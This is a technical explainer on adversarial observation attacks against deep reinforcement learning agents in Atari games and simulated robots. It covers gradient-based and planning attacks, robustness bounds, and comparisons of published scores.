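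Because Atari pictures contain so little, altering one is fundamentally different from altering a sensor reading. If an adversary changes Walker2d's measurements slightly, they may well describe another posture that the robot could really be in. No controller can identify the true posture from that observation alone, so some loss may be unavoidable. In an Atari game, moving a ball or a paddle by even one pixel usually changes the brightness nearby by far more than 1/255, so a change of that size will seldom make one screen look exactly like another. In principle, a program could recover the original picture by comparing the altered one with those that the game can draw. Total failure at 1/255 therefore points mainly to a weakness of the trained network, since the picture still contains the information that the agent needs.

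### The 18 actions and the smaller sets

Farama Foundation's *Environments*, part of the ALE's documentation, numbers the joystick actions from 0 to 17:

| Numbers | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | do nothing |
| 1 | fire |
| 2 to 5 | up, right, left, down |
| 6 to 9 | the four diagonals |
| 10 to 17 | the same eight directions with fire |

A diagonal action combines two simple movements. For example, action 6 executes both "up" and "right", according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. The numbers are only labels, so although "right" is number 3, between "up" and "left", it is not a movement halfway between them.

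By default, most environments leave out the actions that have no effect in the game. Phoenix, a shooting game, keeps 8 of the 18 actions. It responds only to left, right, down and fire, so down-left, left and up-left all do the same thing. Pong keeps six, although the paddle can move in only three ways. Setting `full_action_space=True` restores all 18. Castro compared DQNs using the full and reduced sets and found large differences in some of their scores.

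If an altered image changes a DQN's choice from "up" to "down", the paddle moves the wrong way for four frames before the agent can choose again.

The corresponding error in a robot is usually smaller. Suppose a joint accepts torques from −1 to 1 and the altered observation changes the output from 0.50 to 0.51. The joint then pushes too hard by half a percent of its range. One such error hardly matters, but an adversary can cause similar errors in every joint at every step and choose their directions so that the robot eventually loses its balance.

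### How far a small change moves the policy

Total variation distance measures both cases on one scale. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

The two distributions are the agent's policies for the true observation s and the altered observation ŝ. A DQN gives all the probability to the action with the highest value, so the distance between the distributions is 0 if that action is the same for both observations and 1 if it is different.

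A PPO agent for a robot typically draws its torque from a bell curve with spread σ. If the altered observation moves the centre of the curve by d and leaves the spread unchanged, the distance is

D = 2Φ(d / 2σ) − 1 ≈ d / (σ√(2π))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The approximation has a simple geometric meaning. The two curves cross halfway between their centres, and the probability of a torque beyond that point differs by the area of a strip under the top of the curve. The strip is d wide and 1/(σ√(2π)) high.

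With σ = 0.1 and d = 0.01, the distance is about 0.04. It rises to 0.38 for d = 0.1 and to 0.87 for d = 0.3, by which point the simple approximation no longer works.

Zhang and colleagues print a formula with twice this coefficient, √(2/π) · d/σ, which would give 0.08 in the first example. That fits another convention, which adds up all the differences in probability, so that the distance runs from 0 to 2. Their formula for the DQN and the values above use the scale from 0 to 1. The factor of two matters little in practice for their training method, because they tune the strength of the penalty for each robot.

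Zhang and colleagues also proved that this distance limits how much value an adversary can take away. If V(s) is the value of state s without an adversary and Ṽ(s) its value under the strongest one, then

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R, where R is the largest possible reward in absolute terms and ŝ must lie in the permitted set B(s).

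At γ = 0.99 and R = 1, α is 19,802. All state values lie between −100 and 100, so no adversary can lower a state's value by more than 200. The theorem's limit is therefore informative only if D stays below about 0.01 in every state. With σ = 0.1, this means the centre of the bell curve may move by no more than 0.0025. The earlier example, with D = 0.04, gives a limit of about 790, which is too far above 200 to be useful.

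If an adversary can change a DQN's chosen action in even one state, D is 1 and the bound on the agent's loss is 19,802, which is too large to be useful. Otherwise the bound is 0, which is exact because the agent loses nothing.

The DQN's jump from 0 to 1 depends on the agent being deterministic as well as on the joystick. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous actions, outputs one fixed torque for each observation. If two policies output torques of 0.500 and 0.501, the total variation distance between them is 1, although the robot will move in almost the same way. Zhang and colleagues had to add normally distributed noise to DDPG's actions to obtain a usable distance. Sun and colleagues tested their PPO robots without random variation, so the same problem arises there.

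An agent with discrete actions can still respond gradually to an altered image. An A3C agent playing an Atari game gives each action a probability and samples from them. If an altered image lowers the probability of "up" from 0.52 to 0.49 and raises that of "down" from 0.48 to 0.51, the distance between the old and new probabilities is only 0.03.

The more basic difference is that torques have a natural distance, so nearby torques have similar immediate effects. Joystick actions lack such a distance, and the effect of confusing two of them depends on the game and the moment. "Up" and "up with fire" may be equivalent in one game, while in another the shot decides whether the player survives.

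### When a discrete choice absorbs the change

The same all-or-nothing response can protect an agent. Suppose the network estimates 0.9 for "up" and 0.1 for "down", and an altered image changes these estimates to 0.8 and 0.2. The agent still moves up, so the emulator receives the same input and the probabilities of the next state do not change. A robot's controller has no such cut-off. Unless its network's output is constant near the observation, a small alteration shifts the torque slightly, which changes the robot's posture and its next observation. A good controller may correct this error later.

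Sun and colleagues give this as one reason why Atari agents trained for robustness are much harder to mislead than standard ones. They attacked an agent that Zhang and colleagues had trained to play Bank Heist. Its average score was 1,237 without perturbation and stayed between 1,233 and 1,237 under random noise and five attacks, all at a budget of 1/255. The score of a simulated Walker2d robot trained with the corresponding method fell from 4,487 to 1,042 under their strongest attack. The contrast is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because the robot's budget of 0.05 is not comparable with 1/255 for pixels.

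The Atari task in that experiment was also easier than usual, as Sun and colleagues note. The agent received one picture instead of four, which left an adversary with 7,056 inputs to alter instead of 28,224. The agent also chose from fewer actions, six in most games and four in Pong, so the adversary had fewer wrong actions to aim for.

Sun and colleagues then trained agents on Bank Heist with four stacked frames and the unrestricted set of actions. They used A2C, a close relative of A3C that samples its actions from probabilities. With Zhang and colleagues' penalty added to the training, the score fell 19%, from 1,029 to 836, under the strongest attack at 1/255. The simpler set-up had shown no loss. The change of algorithm may explain part of the difference, because even a small shift in the probabilities changes how often the agent picks each action. The result still suggests that a finite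 list of actions is not enough protection on its own. The preferred action also needs a clear lead over the others, and the agent has to choose it every time.

Standard agents choose from the same joystick actions and often fail completely when their inputs are altered. Whether choosing among discrete actions helps or harms an agent depends on whether its preferred action still ranks highest after the perturbation.

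### A continuous joystick for the same games

Pong and Walker2d differ in their observations, actions and task. The ALE has supported continuous actions since version 0.10.0, released in September 2024, so researchers can now change the type of action while keeping the same games and screen images.

Each action consists of three numbers. The first two describe the position of an imaginary stick, namely its distance r from the centre and its angle θ, and the third controls the fire button. The software converts the position into horizontal and vertical coordinates:

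x = r cos θ, y = r sin θ

It then compares them with a threshold τ. Under the intended rule, the stick counts as pushed right if x is greater than τ, left if x is less than −τ, and centred otherwise. The same applies to up and down. The button counts as pressed if the third number exceeds τ. The emulator therefore still receives one of the 18 ordinary actions.

Suppose an agent puts the stick at r = 0.6 and θ = 150°, which gives x = −0.52 and y = 0.30. The game receives "left" if τ = 0.5, "up-left" if τ = 0.25, and nothing if τ = 0.55.

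The threshold also determines how easily an agent can reach each action. At τ = 0.5 and full deflection, each of the four main directions covers 60° and each diagonal covers 30°. A diagonal requires both coordinates to exceed τ, so r must be greater than τ√2. Above τ = 0.71, the agent cannot move diagonally, and 10 of the 18 actions remain. Experimenters who compare continuous agents should therefore report τ along with the frame skip and other settings.

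This arrangement makes the environment, rather than the agent, switch between actions, so the joystick still does not act like a torque. In the example with τ = 0.5, an altered image that shifts x from −0.52 to −0.51 has no effect on the game, while one that shifts it to −0.49 releases the stick. If the agent adds random variation to its output, the action probabilities change gradually again. With x centred on the threshold and a spread of 0.1, a shift of 0.01 changes the probability of "left" by about 0.04. When x is centred three spreads from the threshold, the same shift changes that probability by only about 0.0005.

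The continuous mode is still useful for a controlled comparison. Because PPO can learn with either kind of action, a researcher could train two PPO agents on the same game and the same images, one with the action list and one with the simulated joystick, and attack both with the same perturbation budget ε. Differences in robustness would then come from the action interface and from what each agent had learned through it.

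Anyone who uses continuous control should check the software version first. The code in Farama's notes for version 0.10.0 compares x with +τ for both "left" and "right", although "left" needs −τ. If the code ran as printed, a positive τ would leave practically no centre position, and a stick at rest would count as "down-left". Scores for continuous actions from before the correction in version 0.12.0 may therefore reflect different controls from those intended.

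The console's joystick triggered only discrete events, as Castro notes, so the imaginary stick doesn't reproduce the original hardware either. The console's continuous controllers were paddles, knobs that players turned in a few games, including Pong and Breakout. The ALE has always reduced paddle control to three options, so its Pong agents have coarser control than human players had in the 1970s.

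The sources differ on whether the new mode restores the paddles. Farama's notes say the main purpose of the change is a "paddle strength" that lets an agent turn a paddle by less than the maximum. Castro, one of the two researchers behind the continuous version, wrote in 2025 that it did not yet support paddles. The printed code may explain the difference. The function that passes actions to the emulator accepts a strength, but the Python program sets it to the agent's second number, which is also the angle of the imaginary stick. An agent playing Pong through that code could not set the direction and strength of a paddle movement independently.

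## How much small changes to the screen image lower scores

Even a budget of 1/255 allows too many altered images for an adversary to try them all. If each of the 7,056 pixels in one processed picture could only rise by one brightness level, fall by one or stay the same, there would be 3⁷⁰⁵⁶ versions, a number with 3,367 digits. Most attacks therefore use the agent's own network to work out which changes do the most damage.

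### One step along the gradient

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, which came from research on image classifiers. Huang and colleagues adapted it to game-playing agents. It starts from a measure of how firmly the agent prefers its chosen action. If y(a | x) is the probability of action a for image x, and a* is the action with the highest probability, this measure is the loss

J(x) = −log y(a* | x)

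The loss is 0.11 when the preferred action has a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1. An adversary that raises the loss therefore makes the agent less likely to take that action.

The gradient ∇ₓJ lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network's weights. The adversary leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image instead, by

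η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x))

The adversary brightens every pixel with a positive slope by ε and darkens every pixel with a negative slope by ε. Suppose three pixels have slopes of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.05. They change by +ε, −ε and +ε, and the loss should rise by about 1.15ε. The third pixel contributes little, but changing it doesn't reduce how much the adversary can change the others, because the limit applies to each pixel separately.

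If the loss were a linear function of the image, this perturbation would raise it as much as any perturbation within the size limit could. For a real network, it only approximates the perturbation that raises the loss most. Huang and colleagues accepted this because the method is fast, requiring one gradient calculation per image.

The adversary has no list of correct moves, so the method treats the agent's preferred action as correct, which it usually is if the agent plays well. The method also treats all other actions as equally bad, which is less reasonable. In Pong, for example, a perturbation can switch the agent from "right" to "right with fire" without affecting the game.

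### Why a DQN's values must become probabilities

A3C and TRPO agents output probabilities, so the formula applies to them directly. A DQN always plays the action with the highest value, which amounts to giving that action a probability of 1 and the rest 0. The loss is then −log 1 = 0, and it stays at 0 for nearby images until the chosen action changes. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the formula produces no perturbation.

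Huang and colleagues therefore converted the values into probabilities with the softmax function:

y(a | x) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ_b exp Q(x, b)

Values of 0.52 for "up" and 0.51 for "down" become probabilities of 0.5025 and 0.4975, which change smoothly with the image. With only these two actions, the gradient of the loss is

∇ₓJ = y(down | x) · ∇ₓ[ Q(x, down) − Q(x, up) ]

The adversary thus changes each pixel in the direction that raises the value of "down" relative to "up". With more actions, the gradient is a sum of such terms, and the actions whose values are closest to the preferred action's have the most weight. Only the adversary uses these probabilities.

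### Repeated steps with projection

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with several small ones. It recalculates the gradient after each step, so it can follow the loss where it curves. In its usual form for images it starts at the true image, x₀ = s, and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Proj[ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ)) ]

Here α is the step size, and Proj is the projection back into the permitted set B(s). For a budget on each pixel, Proj takes any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value and sets it to the nearest permitted value.

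A pixel that starts at level 100 may change by at most one level, in steps of a quarter of a level. If the slope stays positive, the pixel reaches 101 after four steps. The fifth step would take it to 101.25, but the projection puts it back at 101. If changes to the other pixels then make the slope negative, the pixel moves down, whereas under the gradient sign method it would have stayed at 101.

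More steps take more computing time and usually produce a stronger attack, but PGD can still miss the worst image in the ball. It also selects each image only for its effect on the agent's next action, not for its effect on the final score.

### The first experiments

Huang and colleagues attacked agents playing the games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, TRPO and A3C. All the agents used the same network design and took four stacked screen images as input. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and attacked up to three whose scores were within 80% of the maximum at the end of training. In Seaquest, only one A3C agent met this threshold.

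Agents of all three kinds lost points, and DQNs tended to lose the most. In many cases, a budget of ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. Each result is an average over ten games, and the paper shows the scores only as curves, so the results are better evidence that the agents were vulnerable than of how vulnerable each one was.

The team also tried limiting the total change to the image. To keep the comparison fair, they set the limit to the total that would result from changing every input by ε. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the limit is about 28, enough to turn 28 inputs from black to white. For the same ε, a few large changes lowered scores more than tiny changes spread over the whole image, but unlike the tiny changes, they were visible.

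All these attacks were white-box attacks, in which the adversary knows the network's weights. Huang and colleagues tested black-box attacks, in which it doesn't. The adversary trained its own agent on the same game, calculated perturbations for that agent and applied them to the target. In one version, the adversary knew the target's training algorithm but not its starting weights, and in the other it knew neither.

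The attacks became weaker as the adversary knew less, but in most games they still lowered scores considerably, even against agents trained with a different algorithm from the one the adversary used, especially when larger perturbations were allowed. Perturbations made of a few large changes were almost as effective against agents trained with other algorithms. One possible explanation is that such changes often look like game objects, as the false ball in Pong did, and any agent that has learned to follow the ball might follow the false one.

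### Random noise, and one perturbation for ten frames

Kos and Song, working independently at the same time, concentrated on one A3C agent in Pong, which received a smaller picture of 42 × 42 pixels. The gradient sign method was effective against it at ε = 0.001, while random noise did little harm up to 0.02, so the noise had to be more than 20 times as large to do comparable damage. For a weighted sum of 1,764 pixels, the simple estimate used earlier for 84 × 84 pictures gives a factor of √1,764 = 42, which is at least the right order of magnitude.

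The comparison is flawed because Kos and Song drew their noise from the range between 0 and a maximum, so it could only make pixels brighter. At a maximum of 0.05, where the agent's score dropped sharply, the noise raised the average brightness by more than six levels. Some of the drop may therefore have come from the added brightness rather than the randomness.

They also tested how often the adversary has to act, again at ε = 0.001:

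- When it altered only every tenth frame and left the others intact, the attack was not very effective.
- When it calculated a new perturbation every tenth frame and added the same one to the nine frames that followed, the attack was as effective as one with a fresh perturbation for every frame.

The perturbation still works as the ball and the paddles move during those ten frames, so it does not depend on their exact positions. An adversary could therefore calculate one perturbation for every ten frames instead of one for each frame. It could also alter far fewer frames if it chose them well. About 120 perturbations per game, made when the agent predicted that it would score, lowered its score much more than 125 made at regular intervals.

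To see how close the agent was to choosing a different action, Kos and Song mapped its preferred action for images near one real frame. One axis of the map ran in the direction of the worst-case perturbation and the other in a random direction. The map showed many small patches of different actions rather than two large regions with one border between them. It was still fragmented after they merged the actions that move the paddle the same way.

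### Standard DQNs at a budget of 1/255

Later work supplies exact scores. Zhang and colleagues attacked standard DQNs in four Atari games with ten steps of PGD and averaged the results over 50 games. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, repeated the test in the same four games. The first three rows of this table come from Zhang and colleagues and the last from Li and colleagues:

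| Game | No perturbation | PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 | 56 |
| Road Runner | 41,492 | 0 |

In Pong, Freeway and Road Runner, the agents got the lowest possible score or no points. In Bank Heist, the agent's score fell to 4% of its original value.

Li and colleagues also measured −21.0 in Pong and 0.0 in Freeway under attack, but they used the network that Zhang and colleagues had released, so this is a second measurement rather than an independent replication. In Bank Heist, the attack lowered the score from 1,317 to 22. The difference between this and Zhang and colleagues' 56 is too large to be chance over 50 games each, so the two teams' attacks or test settings probably differed. A second attack, which also lowers the probability of the preferred action, reduced the Bank Heist score to 0, so the PGD score was not the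 lowest possible, even for this one network.

The agents received a single picture instead of a stack of four. They also trained for only 6 million frames, according to Zhang and colleagues, whereas 200 million is common in the field. The table does not show whether longer training would have made them less vulnerable.

In Freeway, holding one joystick position earns about 21 points in the default game, so the agent with an altered image scored lower than an agent could with no image. The attack evidently misled the agent rather than just removing useful information.

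Li and colleagues trained an agent using squared errors that scored 21.8 in Freeway without perturbation and 21.7 under PGD. These scores are so close to that of a fixed joystick position that the agent had probably learned to walk forward almost regardless of the image. In the other three games, PGD reduced the scores of agents trained in the same way to −21.0 in Pong, 18.5 in Bank Heist and 0 in Road Runner.

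### Standard agents on simulated robots

A robot's controller outputs torques, so an adversary cannot simply push it from one listed action to another. One approach is to look for the observation that makes the robot take the least valuable action. Zhang and colleagues write the repeated step as

sₖ₊₁ = sₖ − η · Proj[ ∇Q(s₀, π(sₖ)) ]

where η is now the step size and the gradient is taken with respect to sₖ. The policy π receives the altered observation sₖ, but Q judges the resulting action in the true state s₀, where the robot really is. Earlier work had used the altered state in both places, and Zhang and colleagues found the corrected version more successful.

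This attack needs a good estimate of Q, and PPO does not learn one. Zhang and colleagues developed two attacks that avoid the problem:

- The robust Sarsa attack watches the finished agent play and learns action values for its policy from scratch. A penalty keeps these values from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, since erratic values would point the adversary in the wrong direction.
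- The maximal action difference attack does without values and looks for the observation that changes the action distribution most. At the true observation the difference is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero there too. The search therefore adds random movement to its steps.

They tested these attacks on standard PPO agents, again over 50 episodes. The "critic" column refers to an older attack that uses value estimates:

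| Robot | Budget | None | Random noise | Critic | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | Last two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

Under the most damaging attack, the three robots kept 23%, 20% and 17% of their scores. Walker2d lost almost none of its score until the adversary had learned its own action values. Humanoid scored slightly higher with random noise, but its unperturbed score had a standard deviation of more than 1,000 across episodes.

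Agents trained with DDPG also lost most of their scores, which fell from 3,302 to 606 on Hopper, from 1,487 to 142 on Ant and from 1,000 to 92 on a pole-balancing task.

### Why the two tables are not like for like

Atari agents lose their entire score while robots keep about a fifth of theirs, but this doesn't show that Atari agents are more fragile, because the budgets are in different units. Atari budgets are measured in brightness levels and robot budgets in rescaled sensor readings. The budget also varied between robots. In Zhang and colleagues' DDPG experiments, it ranged from 0.05 for Walker2d to 1.5 for Reacher, a simulated arm. A smaller budget would have left the robots with higher scores.

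The Atari agents also used a different learning algorithm (DQN) from the robots (PPO), so the tables cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the algorithm.

The attacks also differed in strength. The table's Atari scores come from one standard attack that focuses on the next action, while the lowest robot scores come from the strongest of five attacks, including one that estimates long-term value.

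The same loss of points means different things in Pong and in the robot tasks. A Pong agent cannot score below −21, and a perfect opponent would produce the same result as the adversary. The robots' scores have no such clear lower limit. Some of Zhang and colleagues' attempts at robust training failed so badly that the Hopper agent scored about 6 without any perturbation, so the standard agent's 734 points under attack still represent some useful movement.

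Each table compares the same agent with and without the perturbation, so the comparison within each table is sound. Both tables show that standard training does not protect an agent against small worst-case changes, but not whether images or sensor readings are the safer input.

### Adversaries that plan over a whole game

The gradient sign method and PGD alter each image separately. A wrong action often does little harm, for example when the ball in Pong is still far away, but a different mistake might lead to a much greater loss several seconds later. Sun and colleagues call such attacks myopic. They proved that several common types of attack can miss the strongest adversary because they do not plan ahead.

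Planning makes the attack a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's environment consists of the agent and the game, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's.

In Sun and colleagues' attack, only the director learns in this way, and the actor works out the pixel changes. The method relies on a proof that at least one of the strongest possible adversaries pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction, so the director only has to learn the direction.

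### An attack from 2026

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even adversaries that plan ahead make too little use of earlier steps. Their attack uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to generate each perturbation from the preceding images, actions and perturbations. It uses three windows of history at once, covering the last 5, 10 and 20 steps.

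The transformer learns from 40,000 recorded games in which five older methods, including random noise, had attacked an agent. These records contain many poor perturbations, so the attack also estimates the advantage of each one, which is its value to the adversary minus the value that the adversary could expect in that situation anyway:

A = Q(s, a, δ) − V(s, a)

Here δ is the perturbation. Replacing A with A / (1 + λ|A|) then limits extreme estimates by keeping their size below 1/λ. During an attack, a separate network predicts the highest advantage available for the current image, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match it. He and colleagues report that this takes 1.6 milliseconds per image in Pong, compared with 5.3 for their version of the gradient sign method. An agent that acts every four frames has 67 milliseconds between decisions, so both attacks would be fast enough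 for live play.

The team attacked DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO agents in six Atari games and averaged ten evaluation runs. These are the white-box results for DQN and PPO:

| Game | DQN, none | DQN, gradient sign | DQN, new attack | PPO, none | PPO, gradient sign | PPO, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 356 | 34 | 7 | 427 | 41 | 7 |
| Pong | 19.8 | −20.3 | −21.0 | 21.0 | −19.6 | −19.9 |
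| Chopper Command | 3,556 | 401 | 409 | 3,843 | 469 | 418 |
| Seaquest | 2,385 | 17 | 18 | 2,108 | 74 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 17,891 | 165 | 51 | 24,584 | 210 | 54 |
| Space Invaders | 1,005 | 124 | 60 | 1,653 | 149 | 61 |

(For PPO in Q*bert, the paper's results table has 2,458.68, but its text has 24,583.68, so the table has probably lost a digit.)

When the attacker has full access to the agent, the gradient sign method already removes most of the score, so a more sophisticated attack can lower it only a little further. In Pong and Chopper Command, the two attacks have nearly equal effects. He and colleagues report an average improvement of about 3% over the best earlier attack that uses rewards. In Seaquest and Space Invaders, the attacked agents scored less than the 108 and 156 points that random play earned in the ALE's first experiments, although the settings differed.

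He and colleagues also limit the Euclidean norm of the perturbation to 1.5 over a stack of four pictures, which is not directly comparable with a limit of 1/255 per input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 28,224 inputs by 1/255 gives a norm of 168/255, or about 0.66, which is less than half of 1.5. A norm of 1.5 would allow changing every input by about 2.3 brightness levels, or changing two inputs completely from black to white.

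The two attacks differ more clearly in the black-box tests, where the adversary trained on substitute agents with different algorithms and network designs from the target's. In Pong, the gradient sign method had almost no effect on the PPO agent, which scored 20.3, while the new attack reduced its score to −19.0. In Breakout, the PPO agent scored 130 under the gradient sign method and 20 under the new attack.

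This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that perturbations made for one agent often worked on others. The results probably differ because all of their agents had the same network design, which made the substitute more similar to the target. Knowing the design may have helped their adversary more than the term "black-box" implies.

The black-box results for Seaquest, Q*bert and Space Invaders are less reliable. Most of the averages in these tables match the white-box averages to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The results for Breakout, Pong and Chopper Command do not have this problem.

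He and colleagues also tested whether two detection programs could recognise the altered images. In Pong, the programs flagged 83% and 77% of the images from the gradient sign method, but only 45% and 35% of those from the new attack. These rates cover only altered images, so they do not measure how often the programs would raise a false alarm during normal play.

### Which agents these attacks cover

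The 2026 attack targeted DQN, TRPO, A3C and PPO, which all date from 2017 or earlier. The Atari agents in the study by He and colleagues had two convolutional layers and one further layer of 256 units, with fewer than 700,000 adjustable weights in total. The other studies in this section also attacked DQNs, sometimes in improved versions, or agents from the policy-gradient family. There is good evidence that standard agents of these kinds fail under small worst-case changes in several Atari games.

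None of these experiments attacked a transformer agent or a world-model agent, which learns to predict how a game will continue and uses the predictions to choose or practise its moves. Such agents exist for Atari, and He and colleagues mention one, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, which plays many of the games with a single network. They borrowed ideas from its predecessor for their adversary, but in their experiments the transformer only generates the perturbations.

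The gradient sign method and PGD can be used against newer agents as well as older ones, provided that the network's action preferences change smoothly with the image or that an adversary can convert its values into such preferences. Their effect on an agent with a longer memory is harder to predict. An altered image stays in an ordinary stack for four steps, but it could affect the decisions of an agent with a longer memory for much longer. On the other hand, the agent might use earlier images, or its own predictions, to correct a misleading one. We cannot tell from the scores of DQN and PPO agents which effect would be stronger.

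## Why some games and some agents fail sooner

An altered image lowers an agent's score only if it changes the chosen action and the new action is worse. How soon the score falls depends on how far the image can shift the network's estimates, how close together those estimates were on the unaltered image, and how much a wrong action reduces the score in that game.

### Small changes add up

A DQN switches from its preferred action a* to another action b when the difference between their estimated values,

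G(x) = Q(x, a*) − Q(x, b)

falls below zero. Suppose G were a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with weight wᵢ for input i. An adversary with budget ε could then lower G by at most

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The usual stack of four pictures has 28,224 inputs. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the adversary can shift G by 28,224 × 0.01 / 255 = 1.11. If each input rises or falls by 1/255 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is √28,224 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.007. The adversary's shift is √28,224 = 168 times as large. If the agent estimates 0.9 for one action and 0.4 for the other, random changes of this size will not affect its choice, but the adversary can reverse it by changing each input by less than half a brightness level.

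Sun and colleagues attacked a standard DQN in Pong, changing each pixel by at most 0.0002, a twentieth of a brightness level. The agent still scored 21 with random noise of that size, but −21 under their learned attack. In Freeway, with a limit of 0.0003, the score stayed at 34 with noise and fell to 9 under the attack.

Unlike the weighted sum, a trained network has weights of different sizes, so the effect of a change depends on the total of those sizes rather than the number of inputs. The network's slopes also change with the image, which makes the calculation less reliable for larger budgets. If the experimenter keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1, a black pixel can only become brighter. In a game with a black background, this rules out about half of the changes the adversary would make.

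Input size alone doesn't explain total failure. The agents that Zhang and colleagues attacked received a single picture, a quarter of the usual input, and still failed at 1/255. Larger weights can make up for part of the difference. With 7,056 inputs and weights of 0.02, random noise has the same effect as in the first example, and the adversary can still cause a shift of up to 0.55.

Agents with very few inputs also fail if the budget is large enough. Sun and colleagues attacked a standard PPO agent on Hopper, which has 11 inputs, with a budget of 0.075. The attack cut its score from 3,167 to 160, while random noise cut it to 2,101. For 11 equal weights the ratio is √11, or about 3.3, so noise should do noticeable harm. But Zhang and colleagues' Hopper agent lost only 8% of its score to noise at the same budget, so Sun and colleagues' result may match this prediction by coincidence.

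### Learned and true action gaps

The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. The learned gap is calculated from the network's value estimates, and the true gap from the values under the best possible policy.

In Pong, the true gap in value between the right move and a wrong one is close to zero most of the time, because the agent can undo a wrong move while the ball is far away. When the ball is about to arrive and the paddle has just enough time to reach it, a wrong move loses the point. Even then, the network may estimate almost the same value for both moves. The agent still plays perfectly as long as its estimate for the right move is slightly higher, but a tiny shift in the estimates is enough to make it choose the wrong move and lose the point.

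Ordinary DQN training does little to prevent this. It reduces the error in the estimated values but sets no minimum for the margin between them. Each training example also corrects only the value of the action the agent took. In one of Li and colleagues' set-ups, the agent acted at random in only 1% of decisions by the end of training. With six actions available, it would then pick any particular inferior action at random about once in 600 decisions, so the network has little recent evidence of how much worse that action is.

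The true cost of action aₜ in state sₜ is

ℓₜ = V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)

where V* and Q* are values under the best possible policy. Compared with that policy, an agent's expected discounted return from the start of the game is lower by exactly

E[ ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + … ]

because the value terms of successive steps cancel. The learned gap determines when an altered image changes the action, but only the true cost enters the sum. A switch between two equivalent actions costs nothing, however often it happens.

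In Atari games, several actions are often tied for best. Li and colleagues assume that a small perturbation never changes which actions are best. They support this with a theorem that is informative only if few states have more than one best action, and they say the set of such states is nearly empty in most complex environments. Pong is an exception because it has six actions for three paddle movements. The assumption may still hold in Pong, since the tied actions can remain tied in the altered image, but the theorem does not support it there.

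In Boxing, how much an attack changes a policy seems to be a poor guide to how much it lowers the score. Sun and colleagues' DQN scored 96 without perturbation. It scored 95 under an attack that changed the action probabilities as much as possible, 53 under one that lowered the probability of the preferred action, and 19 under the learned attack. All three attacks had a budget of 0.001. The first may have shifted the probabilities without often changing the preferred action.

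Changing the learned gap directly gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to DQN training that applies whenever some image within the budget brings another action's estimate too close to the preferred action's. Their Pong agent scored 21 under the attack that had reduced the standard agent's score to −21. Neither experiment measured the true gaps, so the scores don't show how often a small learned gap coincided with a serious mistake.

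### A few pixels can decide the game

Pong depends on a ball that covers only a few pixels. When Huang and colleagues allowed large changes to a few pixels, their attack altered those with the largest gradients. This created a false ball, which made the agent miss the real one and lose the point. The network had evidently learned that a bright spot in that part of the screen matters.

This does not explain why tiny changes spread over the whole image also work. Suppose G depended on only 20 inputs, each with a weight of 0.5. Changing all of them by 1/255 would shift G by 0.04, whereas turning two of them from black to white could shift it by 1. With 28,224 weights of 0.01, the tiny changes shift G by 1.11 and the two large ones by only 0.02. An agent that looked only at the ball and the paddles would therefore withstand small changes but be vulnerable to large local ones. Standard Pong agents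 fail under both kinds of change, so their networks must also respond to parts of the screen that are irrelevant to the game. Kos and Song's finding that one perturbation keeps working for ten frames, while the ball moves, also suggests this.

Small details may matter in robot control as well. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that control simulated robots from camera images, then tried to undo the attacks with filters such as JPEG compression. Among eight tasks, filtering helped most when a robot arm had to slide a plate and least when a cart had to balance a thin pole. They suggest that the filters blur the pole along with the perturbation, though they did not test this separately.

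### From wrong actions to lost points

The lowest score requires a different pattern of mistakes in Freeway than in Pong. In Freeway, an agent scores 0 if it never gets the chicken across the road. A crossing takes a long run of mostly upward moves, so the adversary only has to keep interrupting that run. Random play with sticky actions also scores 0. In Pong, play restarts after each point, so the adversary has to make the agent miss repeatedly to bring the score down to −21.

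Mistakes can also have effects long after they occur. The upper limit that Zhang and colleagues proved for an agent's loss contains the factor 1 + γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the agent look ten times as far ahead and increases this factor from 91 to 9,901, or about 109 times. The term is squared because a wrong action can reduce the rewards of all later steps, and the adversary can try to cause one at every step. The actual loss is usually far below the limit because most mistakes in most games can be corrected.

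If a few moments account for most of the loss, an adversary needs to alter only the images from those moments. In 2017, Lin and colleagues studied an adversary that could alter observations at only some time steps. According to Zhang and colleagues, it used a generative model to plan how to lure the agent into a chosen state. Kos and Song's attack on Pong did more damage with well-timed perturbations than with regularly spaced ones.

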